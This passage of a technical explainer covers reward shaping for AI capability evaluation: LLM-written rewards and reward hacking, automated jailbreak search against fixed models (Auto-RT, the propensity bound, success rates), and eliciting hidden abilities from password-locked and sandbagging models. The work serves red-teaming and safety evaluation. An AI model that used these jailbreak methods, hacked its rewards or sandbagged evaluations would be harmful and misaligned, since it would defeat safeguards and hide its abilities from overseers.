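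The two kinds of kept bonus differ in how much an attempt can collect. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which attempts score best but cannot accumulate, whereas a bonus given at every step can favour long attempts over finished ones. The total of a one-time bonus has a known maximum, so evaluators can work out the most it could lower the success rate. The maximum total of a per-step bonus grows with the number of steps allowed.

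Fading a bonus to zero restores the original ranking, but the search has to be trying policy B when that happens. If it produces only A by then, every group fails and nothing leads the search back to B. Wang's prediction experiments included both outcomes. When the reward faded slowly, performance began to decline while the weight was still above about two-thirds of its starting value, and it did not recover after the reward was gone. When the reward faded out early, while the agent was still improving, the agent kept working, with a 40.1% success rate compared with 49.5% without the reward. Evaluators can't know in advance when to fade the bonus, so they should save copies of the searcher before and during the fade.

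A curriculum avoids the conflict because it rewards only completed tasks and makes the tasks easier at first. Beliaev's method, for example, shows the model the opening of a correct solution. A curriculum can also select tasks of suitable difficulty. Singh and colleagues drew 24 problems at a time and trained mainly on the six with a predicted success rate closest to 50%. For the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, but plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point. An evaluator with a single hard task would first have to write easier versions to choose from.

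### Rewards written by a language model

Writing shaping rewards takes skill, so researchers have tried to delegate it. Wang, Tang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for 13 simulated environments, nine of them grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared functions written in one go with functions that the model revised up to three times after short trial runs. Most conditions had ten training runs each. Success rates in four of the grid worlds show how much the result varied:

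| Environment | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly where the unshaped agent almost never succeeded and the task had clear intermediate steps. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the unshaped agent already succeeded fairly often, every shaped version did worse on average.

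The most damaging failure was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. A potential difference would have given no net reward for circling, because each circle returns the agent to the same state and therefore the same potential. The other common failure was misuse of the environment's interface, such as confusing the codes for different actions. It disappeared when the prompt described the interface completely.

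On DoorKey, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results, and chance in training accounted for almost none, so it makes sense to generate several functions and test them. Picking the best of three after short trials reached 92.3%, close to the result for revision. The evidence for revision is weaker than it appears in the table, because the prompt for the revised functions also listed common mistakes. When both versions got the same full prompt, none of the six differences (three language models on two tasks) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

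Their automatic check for reward hacking flagged any function with an average shaped reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. In a small rerun on KeyCorridor, removing the check raised success from 71% to 100%. A shaped search that is working can also show high reward and a low success rate just before its first successes, so this pattern is a reason to read transcripts before rewriting anything.

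### Potentials supplied by a model

A model's judgement is safer to use as a potential than as the reward itself. Müller and Kudenko gave a small vision-language model pairs of images from simulated robot tasks and a description of the goal, then asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a scoring model on the answers, capped its output and set it to zero at the end of each episode. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used such scores as the reward, so systematic errors could teach the robot the wrong behaviour. When the scores are used as a potential, errors can slow learning but don't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko found that labels from small, cheap models still sped up learning.

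Hounwanou and colleagues propose the same arrangement for text, with a language model that splits a task into sub-goals and scores progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They don't claim that it improves performance. On 20 grid-world tasks, the model's plans covered 54.8% of the sub-goals people had listed, and each plan contained about five other sub-goals that matched none on the list.

Their algorithm also adds and subtracts scores that don't cancel when the sub-goal changes. It adds the new state's score on the old sub-goal, then subtracts that state's score on the new one. An agent that has just completed a sub-goal might score 1 on it and 0 on the next, so it would keep nearly the whole point as a milestone bonus. Enough of these bonuses could put a policy like A ahead again. Treating the current sub-goal as part of the state fixes this, because the score added on arrival then refers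 to the new sub-goal. The agent loses the old score at the switch, and the sum telescopes as the proof requires.

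## Rewarding near-misses when red-teaming a fixed model

Red-teaming means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, so that its developer can fix weaknesses before release. The target model's weights stay fixed while a searcher writes prompts. In the simplest version, each attempt is one prompt and one response, with no milestones in between. Potential-based shaping can't help here because every attempt goes straight from the starting state to the end, so shaping adds the same constant to every reward. Evaluators need other ways to tell a near miss from a hopeless prompt.

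Successes can be very rare. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tried about 5,100 prompts for each of four prohibited behaviours on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, and none succeeded. For a copy they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, they estimated an 89% to 99% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The original model could therefore produce the responses but was refusing to. No successes in 5,100 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.06%. Even at that rate, 96% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success.

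Several kinds of reward can separate one failed prompt from another. They differ in what evaluators need to have:

| Reward | What it needs | Signal when the target refuses every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's graded score | Responses | None, if every refusal scores zero |
| Probability of a wanted response | The target's token probabilities | Yes |
| A weakened target's verdict, added to the target's | A weakened copy | Yes, if the copy complies with some prompts |
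| Propensity bound | Token probabilities and a weakened copy | Yes |

### Grading the response

The simplest change is to replace pass or fail with a score. Burzyński and colleagues had a judge score each response from 0 to 100 against a strict rubric, which gave no credit for merely avoiding a refusal or discussing the topic in general terms. As a baseline, they trained searchers directly on the original target with this score as the reward. They tested this baseline on Gemma for four behaviours, with the target's reasoning on and off, using three training runs for each combination. None of the final searchers obtained a response that met even one of the rubric's six content criteria. A graded score is still sparse if every refusal gets zero. Evaluators could give some credit for any answer that isn't a refusal, but the search might then converge on vague answers.

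Rules make a graded score easier to check. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a language model to write both the attack goals and the rules for grading each one. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of over 1,300 unexpected behaviour patterns in open-weight models, used rubrics made of yes-or-no questions. The searches often exploited gaps in these rubrics. For example, an early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. To close the gaps, people labelled transcripts that the search had found under a draft rubric, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge agreed with their labels. Evaluators should also revise their rubrics using labelled transcripts from the search, because transcripts from ordinary use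 would rarely contain the cases that a search exploits.

Random variation in a judge's scores can also become a training signal. When Burzyński and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same responses, its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed 92.9% of the time. If all the prompts in a group are equally bad but their scores vary slightly, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those scores, so the random variation produces updates of the usual size.

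Evaluators can estimate how much each part of a prompt contributed to its score by masking. They remove one part, send the rest to the target again, and credit the part with the drop in score. If a prompt scores 60 and the version without its second sentence scores 20, they credit that sentence with 40. This takes one more response per part, and the estimates can mislead when parts interact. If either of two sentences would have been enough to get the score, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. Masking is also little help until a prompt gets a non-zero score, because a refused prompt will usually still score zero with a part missing.

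### The probability of a wanted response

Evaluators who can read the target's token probabilities don't have to wait for a success. In the simplest version of the search that Li and colleagues built, the wanted behaviour is an exact response y, and the reward for a prompt x is

log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives that response to that prompt. The computer finds it by adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, without sampling anything. Suppose one prompt gives the response a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and another gives it 10⁻²⁰. Both would fail every time in practice, but the second earns about 23 more (all logarithms here are natural).

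Li and colleagues trained their investigator models in three stages. First, they collected ordinary prompts and the target's responses, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Second, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired response, and training favoured the prompt in each pair that made the response more probable. Unless the two prompts tied, the investigator could learn from a pair even when both failed to produce the response. Third, further rounds penalised prompts that earlier investigators would have written, because the search tended to settle on one uninteresting way of obtaining the response.

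The full objective also rewards variety and fluent language:

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ × (entropy of the investigator's prompts) − β₂ × E[−log p(x)]

Entropy measures how varied the prompts are, and p(x) is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text under the target. With both weights at 1, the expression for a given response equals log p(y) minus the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the investigator's distribution and p(x | y). The best investigator would then produce each prompt in proportion to how often it precedes that response in text the target generates freely.

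Besides making prompts more readable, the fluency term therefore lowers the reward for effective prompts that nobody is likely to write. Evaluators should keep it if they want to know what ordinary users might encounter, but give it little weight if they want to know what a determined attacker could achieve.

For behaviours that a rubric describes, Li and colleagues replaced the exact response with the probability that a judge model assigns to the wanted answer on the rubric. They first searched for a response that would satisfy the rubric, then for a prompt that would elicit it. They reported a 98% success rate on harmful requests against Llama 3.3 70B, and over 80% on a set of open-ended aberrant behaviours.

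Rewarding a prompt for making one particular response more likely overlooks other responses that show the same behaviour. If a behaviour has a million equally likely wordings, each wording has only a millionth of the behaviour's total probability. A prompt that doubles this total by making only other wordings more likely earns no extra reward. One way around this is to use a weakened version of the target model, which can supply many different responses that show the behaviour.

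### Auto-RT: adding the weakened target's verdict

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, used a weakened target in the most direct way. Their searcher writes general instructions for rewording requests, and a second model applies them to particular requests. The resulting prompt goes to both the target and a weakened copy of it, and a safety classifier judges the two responses:

| Weakened copy's response | Target's response | Reward |
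|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or harmful | 0 |
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 2 |

The middle row is the near miss. It gives the searcher something to learn from while the target still refuses everything.

In the top row, a prompt that defeats the target but not the weakened copy gets a reward of 0, even though it is a terminal success. Liu and colleagues started from the sum of the two verdicts, which would give such a prompt 1. They set the reward to 0 whenever the copy's response was safe, because they found that the target's usually was too. Evaluators who use this reward should record the target's verdict separately so that they don't lose these successes.

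The searcher keeps the bonus for a near miss, so the bonus can make a worse prompt score higher than a better one. A prompt that always works on the weakened copy and never on the target earns 1 on average. A prompt that works on both in 40% of attempts, and on neither in the rest, earns 0.8, so the search would favor the first prompt even though it is useless against the target. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their shaping doesn't have the form of a potential function, and say that the choice of weakened copy is therefore crucial. A copy that is too similar to the target refuses nearly as often and adds little signal, while one that is too weak responds to prompts that provide no information about the target.

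To choose a copy, they fine-tuned the target on increasing amounts of toxic data, producing a series of progressively weaker models, and sent the same prompts to each. If fine-tuning only removed safeguards, a prompt that worked on one copy would also work on all the weaker ones. An "inverse" is a model that gives a harmful response where a weaker one gives a safe response. If 0 means safe and 1 means harmful, a prompt with the verdicts 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ordered from strongest to weakest model, has its first inverse at the third model. A model's First Inverse Rate is the share of prompts for which it is the first inverse.

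Liu and colleagues chose the last copy before this rate rises sharply. They interpret the rise as a sign that the toxic data has begun to damage the model's ability to generate text, so its responses no longer reflect the target's weaknesses. They tested six copies for each of six targets, and the copy just before the rise gave the best attack results. Weaker copies responded harmfully more often but didn't improve the search. The rule has no numerical threshold, so two evaluators could read the same graph differently.

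### What the weakened target added

Auto-RT made a second change at the same time, to the rewards for variety and for preserving the meaning of the request. Plain reinforcement learning gave the searcher these side rewards alongside the reward for harmful responses. When nearly every response is safe, only the side rewards vary, so the search drifts towards maximising them. Auto-RT instead treats variety and preserved meaning as conditions and checks them first. If a prompt fails one, the attempt ends with a penalty; otherwise, the reward depends only on the safety verdicts.

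Liu and colleagues tested each change alone on 16 targets. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are useful only for comparing methods:

| Target | Few-shot prompting | Plain reinforcement learning | Early ending only | Weakened target only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.84% | 0.50% | 0.62% | 8.20% | 13.50% |
| Vicuna 7B | 29.58% | 31.95% | 36.54% | 40.50% | 56.40% |
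| Gemma 2 2B | 5.64% | 6.15% | 7.38% | 25.30% | 48.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.42% | 14.55% | 15.00% | 14.60% | 15.00% |
| R2D2 | 27.18% | 8.60% | 9.07% | 9.80% | 12.45% |
| Average of all 16 | 21.3% | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% | 38.4% |

On average, early ending alone added 2.9 percentage points to plain reinforcement learning, and the weakened target alone added 7.4. Together they added 16.6, more than the sum of their separate gains, presumably because the denser safety reward works best when side rewards don't compete with it. The gain was largest on some of the targets where plain reinforcement learning found little, such as Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3 8B, the weakened target made almost no difference.

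The most striking gain, from 0.50% to 13.50% on Llama 2 7B Chat, is large in large part because the baseline was weak. Few-shot prompting, in which the searcher model sees four examples and needs no training, reached 6.84% on that target. Across all 16 targets, few-shot prompting did about as well as plain reinforcement learning, and on R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks, it did more than twice as well as Auto-RT. A shaped search should have to beat the best method that takes little compute, since unshaped training can leave a searcher worse than when it started.

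Two features of the scoring could inflate the rates. Each rate is an average over the 100 best sets of instructions, which were chosen by their success on the same test requests used to calculate the rate. The same safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, also seems to have been used for both the training reward and the test scoring, so a searcher that learned to fool it would have scored well on the test.

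Used alone, the weakened target also made the searcher's instructions more alike on 11 of the 16 targets and less alike on only three, although Liu and colleagues conclude that both it and early ending helped diversity. Early ending offset the loss of variety when they used the two together. An evaluator who wants to find many distinct weaknesses should check variety separately from the success rate.

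The method can work without access to the target's weights. For two models of about 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues treated the weights as unavailable and made the weakened version by placing examples in the model's context. The success rate rose from 4.99% to 14.88% on Llama 3 70B and from 4.53% to 14.47% on Qwen 2.5 72B.

### The propensity bound

Auto-RT gives every near miss the same reward, even though one prompt may bring the target model close to the behaviour while another brings it no closer. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced a finer measure called the propensity bound (PRBO). Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the lab was looking for behaviours so rare that the reward was sparse. It therefore sampled responses from a separate model, called the proposal, to get a smoother reward.

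The method rests on importance weighting, a way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target gives response y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. For any function f,

E_p[f(y)] = Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × f(y) = E_q[f(y) × p(y)/q(y)]

where E_p and E_q are averages over the target's and the proposal's responses. The ratio p(y)/q(y) corrects for how much more often the proposal gives the response. If the proposal gives it half the time and the target once in 1,000 attempts, each occurrence counts for 0.002. The equation requires the proposal to be able to give every response that the target can.

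The weights can differ by many orders of magnitude for long responses, so a few samples would dominate the average. PRBO works with logarithms instead. Let S be the judge's score and λ a positive number that sets how much the score matters. Applying importance weighting to exp(λS) gives

log E_p[exp(λS)] = log E_q[exp(λS + log p − log q)] ≥ E_q[λS + log p − log q]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The left side depends only on the target's behavior and rises as high-scoring responses become more likely. The right side is easy to estimate by sampling a response from the proposal, scoring it, and computing its log-probability under both models. The searcher's reward is λS + log p − log q.

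### A worked case

Suppose S is 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, λ is 10, and the target shows the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts. The quantity on the left is log(0.999 + 0.001 × e¹⁰) = 3.14. Assume that the proposal shows the behaviour more often but otherwise words its responses as the target does. If it shows the behaviour half the time, the bound is

0.5 × [10 + log(0.001/0.5)] + 0.5 × [0 + log(0.999/0.5)] = 2.24

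Other proposals give other values:

| Share of the proposal's responses that show the behaviour | Bound | Lowest rate for the target that the bound implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the target itself) | 0.01 | 0.00005% |
| 50% | 2.24 | 0.038% |
| 95.7% (the best possible) | 3.14 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 3.09 | 0.095% |

When S is only 0 or 1, the left-hand side equals log(1 + r(e^λ − 1)), where r is the rate at which the target shows the behaviour. The last column uses this formula. Using the target as its own proposal gives a valid but nearly useless bound. A proposal that always shows the behaviour gives a bound close to the true value, so a strongly weakened target is a natural choice.

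Now suppose the searcher finds a prompt that doubles the target's rate to 2 in 1,000. With the proposal that always shows the behaviour, the reward rises by log 2, or about 0.69. If we sampled the target directly, the expected number of successes in a group of 64 would rise only from 0.064 to 0.128, so most groups would still contain none. For a much rarer behaviour, going from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the reward, although we could not detect the change with any practical number of samples from the target.

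The bound weakens when the proposal words the behaviour differently from the target, because log p − log q becomes more negative with every token. An average loss of 0.05 per token over a 300-token response lowers the bound by 15, from 3.09 to −11.9. A good proposal should therefore remove the target's refusals and change little else. Evaluators also need the probability that the target assigns to the proposal's text, which usually requires access to the target's weights.

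### Setting the weight on the judge's score

The choice of λ limits how rare a behaviour the search can look for. A harmless prompt that both models answer the same way gets a reward of about 0, because S is 0 and the two log-probabilities cancel. A prompt on which the proposal always shows the behaviour gets λ + log r, which is above 0 only if r is greater than e^(−λ), or about 1 in 22,000 when λ is 10. For rarer behaviours, harmless prompts get a higher reward.

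If λ is too large, the judge's score outweighs the correction. Suppose λ is 200. A prompt that elicits the behaviour from the proposal every time but from the target once in a billion attempts gets a reward of about 179. A prompt that elicits it from the proposal 90% of the time and from the target once in 100 attempts gets about 176. The search would choose the first prompt, although the second is ten million times more likely to work on the target.

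Burzyński and colleagues found that the choice of λ matters. Their scores ran from −100 to 0, so a λ of 1.1 made the difference between the worst and best scores worth 110. They tried values from 0.9 to 2.5 on one behaviour, using the original reward and two versions of a later one. With one of those versions, λ = 1.1 gave a 19.9% success rate on the original target and λ = 1.3 gave 0.8%. Every other setting they reported gave zero. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, so some of the difference may be luck. Even so, an evaluator who tried a single value and found nothing would have learned very little about the target.

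The successful version, which Transluce also introduced, takes one response from the proposal and one from the target. Its reward is

max{λS(y_q) + log p(y_q) − log q(y_q), λS(y_p)} − log 2

where y_q is the proposal's response and y_p the target's. The proposal supplies a signal while successes are rare, and the target's own responses take over as they become common. Call the two terms inside the braces a and b. The averages of e^a and e^b both equal E_p[exp(λS)], so the average of (e^a + e^b)/2 does too. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of log[(e^a + e^b)/2]. Since e^a + e^b is never less than the larger of its two parts, the result is at least the average of max(a, b) − log 2. The subtraction keeps the reward a valid lower bound on average, and it makes no difference to GRPO if every prompt in the group receives it.

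### Where the bound has worked

According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce used PRBO to search for realistic prompts against models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The search found behaviours the lab had not known about, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. For its later WeirdChat catalogue, the lab sampled many new responses to estimate how common each behaviour was. Some appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently. Resampling is the right way to report a rate once the search has made the behaviour common enough to count.

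Burzyński and colleagues used PRBO as a baseline for their own method, a curriculum of progressively less weakened targets. They trained searchers on eight prohibited behaviours at once and tested them on 39 others, always against the original target. Against Gemma 4 31B, the average success rate on the new behaviours was 60.0% with PRBO, compared with 7.0% for searchers trained directly on the target. Two of the three direct training runs had almost no success. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which direct training could already defeat, the rates were 62.8% with PRBO and 56.4% with direct training.

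PRBO did much worse when each searcher trained on a single, especially difficult behaviour. Its average success rate was above 1% in only one of 12 combinations of behaviour and target. Often the searcher refused to write the prompts, and training never overcame the refusals. On one behaviour, Burzyński and colleagues first fine-tuned the searcher to stop refusing, but only one of three runs then succeeded. Without this fine-tuning, all three runs failed even when the group size was increased from 64 to 256. Training on several behaviours may help because the searcher can learn from the easier ones first. A dense reward can't rank prompts that the searcher never writes, so evaluators should measure the searcher's own refusal rate before they interpret a failed search.

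Some of these failures were near misses. For one behaviour on Gemma, the PRBO searchers got past the refusals and earned high partial scores but had no terminal successes. Of the responses they obtained, 95.6% met at least one of the rubric's six content criteria, 26.6% met at least four, and none met all six.

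## Rewarding partial progress when the model or its scaffold is tuned

Red-teaming searches over prompts without changing the target model's weights. Evaluators can also train the target or tune its scaffold. Anyone who has the weights could do the same, so an evaluation that only uses prompting may miss what a modest amount of training would add. But if a model passes a test only after training, evaluators have to ask whether the training brought out an ability or taught it, and this is harder to answer when the training gave partial credit.

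### Steps in tuning a model

Evaluators start by setting aside tasks for the final test, as METR's guidelines recommend. If they plan to choose among settings or stopping points, they should use a third set of tasks for that choice, separate from the tuning and test sets.

Evaluators then measure how often the untrained model achieves terminal success to decide whether they need partial credit. If it succeeds once in 30 attempts, most GRPO groups of 64 contain a success, so terminal reward alone may be enough. If it succeeds once in 10,000, almost no groups contain one, and evaluators have to raise the starting success rate or reward something short of success.

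Next, the evaluators write the reward, which is the only place they give partial credit, and fix the budget of attempts and updates. After training, they freeze the weights, run the model on the held-out tasks and count only terminal successes.

A bad reward does more damage when evaluators train the target model than when they search for prompts. In a prompt search, they can discard a searcher that has learned to collect milestone rewards without finishing the task, and the target is unchanged. Training changes the target itself, and a model that has learned to collect these rewards may do worse on the full task than it did before. Evaluators should therefore save copies during training and check whether each one can complete the full task.

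### Hiding an ability to see whether training finds it

If training fails to elicit an ability, the model may lack it, or the method may have missed it. To separate these explanations, researchers build models with deliberately hidden abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the first design in 2024 in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows how much performance a good elicitation method should recover without it.

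They locked four abilities, mostly in models of about 7 billion parameters: writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

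The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Evaluators who have only mediocre examples could therefore underestimate a strong model however many examples they use.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which doesn't need good demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. One of their methods was expert iteration. In each round, the model answered 640 problems once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random. They ran 50 rounds, which produced 32,000 answers.

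This method depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, 53% of rounds of 640 answers contain no correct answer (0.999^640). In those rounds, the model trains on 64 of its own failures picked at random. Partial credit would select the better failures instead. It would also favour problems on which partial credit is easy to get, unless evaluators compare answers to the same problem.

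Greenblatt and colleagues found that results depended on the starting rate, as this arithmetic predicts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability on the two code tasks, but only when the locked model imitated a weak model that was good enough. On mathematics, a model that imitated the 1-billion-parameter Pythia rarely produced a good solution, and training recovered less of its ability. When a model was locked to produce random tokens, training had almost nothing to reinforce.

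They then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with a continuous one, which is the closest these experiments come to testing partial credit. For explanations of faulty code, the reward measured how close the answer was in meaning to a reference explanation. For code writing, it was a rating from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training became somewhat faster, but overall results were about the same. Performance on code writing eventually fell because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

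Fine-tuning on a few mediocre demonstrations (as few as 16) before reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. An evaluator whose model rarely succeeds at the start should probably try this before designing milestones, since it leaves the reward for final success unchanged.

These locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the locked models were still attempting the task, which gave reinforcement learning some signal that a real model with a hidden ability might not provide. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

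### Harder locks and a blind audit

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the lock harder to undo with circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability from these models on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, recovered it. Steering the models' internal activations did not work well. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

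AISI led a more realistic test, in which the evaluators didn't know which models had hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they concealed their true ability during evaluations. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles.

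Without training, that team correctly classified one of the five models. It then fine-tuned models on many repetitions of a single correct transcript from a stronger model. The gains raised the team's probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's security puzzles, but a later test showed that training on one transcript would have worked there too.

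Other training did less well. Anti-refusal training did not raise either sandbagger's scores and usually made the models worse. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with it but often used training requests much closer to the test questions. Training on one task improved Cedar's results on another, with a gain of 17 percentage points on the security puzzles after one science transcript. Oak gained 7 points on reasoning questions after training on a transcript of that task, but nothing on the puzzles.

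Demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research, and they can disrupt a reasoning model's own way of working. Taylor and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning in such cases if evaluators can reliably judge the output's quality. They did not test this, but code performance fell when GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the ratings, which supports the need for reliable evaluators. Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model attempts, and a model may avoid the successes that training would reinforce.

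### Did training bring out the ability or teach it?

Hidden-ability models can serve as positive controls because they show whether a method can find an ability that is there. They don't show that every gain from training reflects an ability the model already had. Oak improved by about 35 points on the security puzzles after one demonstration but by only 13 when it received its password, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. Some of it may have come from selection, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation.

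Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability if it shows that ability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) draws a similar line for training, between making behaviour that a model can already reach more likely and extending what it can reach. The type of training doesn't show which has happened. Good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does.

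Researchers have proposed several tests, and the most developed is to measure how little training the gain required. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that a model absorbs from n training examples:

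EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on answer i just before it trains on that answer, and L is the final model's average error on new examples. Errors are in bits, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of one in four has an error of 2 bits.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options and both end with an error of 0.2 bits. The first gets there after a single example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 900 bits, which means it had to absorb about 500 times as much information. *Bits That Count* applied EDL to several families of language models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

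AISI's audit contains a counterexample, in which one example was enough to teach models something new. A single demonstration of tic-tac-toe took most of the models it was tried on to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves. Donoway and colleagues show more generally that a single example can eliminate all but one possible rule. They also warn that rapid early gains may come from learning the answer format, so evaluators should score only the answer.

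The test can also miss an ability that a model already has. The locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover their performance on exam questions, even though they had the ability by design. EDL also depends on the training method, and its formula needs a correct answer for each example. Reinforcement learning supplies only rewards, so evaluators can't apply the formula directly to a shaped search.

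Another test is transfer to held-out tasks. If training on one task improves several others, it may have removed a general obstacle, as it did with Cedar. But Llama 3.1 8B, the auditing team's honest comparison model, gained 10 points on reasoning questions after training on a programming transcript. Transfer is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability, and Oak shows that a lack of transfer is weak evidence against one.

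Evaluators can also give the same training to a model that they believe lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill. Llama 3.1 8B was a well-chosen control for Cedar, which had learned to imitate it. Yet Llama also gained 10 points from a single reasoning transcript, and nobody could tell whether it had learned something or had been underperforming for harmless reasons. A control model may also be worse at learning in general. The target could then learn a new skill faster, and evaluators would mistake the difference for a hidden ability.

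The training data is worth varying as well as the model. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's poor answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though much less than they did with good demonstrations. Scores can therefore improve somewhat even when the data contains little to learn from.

### What milestone rewards tell the model

Milestone rewards provide information beyond whether the model finally succeeded. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a verdict on terminal success carries at most 0.011 bits per attempt on average. A milestone that one attempt in ten reaches can carry 0.47 bits, about 40 times as much. The model won't absorb all of this information, but it can learn far more from the milestone reward.

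The content of the information in milestone rewards matters more than the amount. Someone who knows how to complete the task chose the milestones, so the model can learn from the rewards which intermediate states lead to completion. A model that can carry out every step but can't plan the sequence may learn the plan this way, in which case the milestone list has supplied knowledge the model lacked.

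The line can become blurred on a long task. Suppose a task has ten stages and the model has a 10% chance of passing each. Before training, it would complete the whole task once in 10 billion attempts, too rarely for an evaluator to observe on any realistic budget, even though it could sometimes pass each individual stage. If milestone rewards raise its chance of passing each stage to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time.

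For some decisions the label doesn't matter. If the concern is what someone could do with stolen weights and a given budget, evaluators can report the success rate after training and describe the training that produced it. They have to include the milestones, because someone without the same knowledge couldn't write the same reward.

Evaluators can test how much of the solution the milestones revealed by listing them in the untrained model's prompt. If it then succeeds about as often as the trained model, it probably lacked only the plan. Evaluators should also include held-out tasks that require different intermediate steps. A model that has learned only the rewarded route should do badly on those.

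### Tuning the scaffold

Changing the scaffold does not change the model's weights, but it raises a similar problem because a scaffold can supply a plan that the model lacks. Some automated methods search over prompts or workflows, while others rewrite the program around the model, including its tools.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, kept all of these fixed and trained a small controller to choose what the agent does next. Their term for the scaffold is the harness. At each step, the controller picks one of seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. It learns from recorded runs, each of which has a final mark G between 0 and 1. A run's choices receive the weight

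exp(A/β), with A = G − the average mark for the same task

where β sets how strongly training favours the better runs. Subtracting the average means that a good run on a hard task can count for more than a mediocre run on an easy one.

Yi and Song give no reward for individual operations because such a bonus can change the best policy, as can a milestone bonus that the agent keeps. In their proof, an agent earns 1 for submitting its work and 0 for checking it, so a bonus of more than 1 for checking makes checking the best choice even though it fails the task. The proof does not show that this usually happens. Potential-based shaping would not change the best policy, but it would have no effect on this update, as with GRPO.

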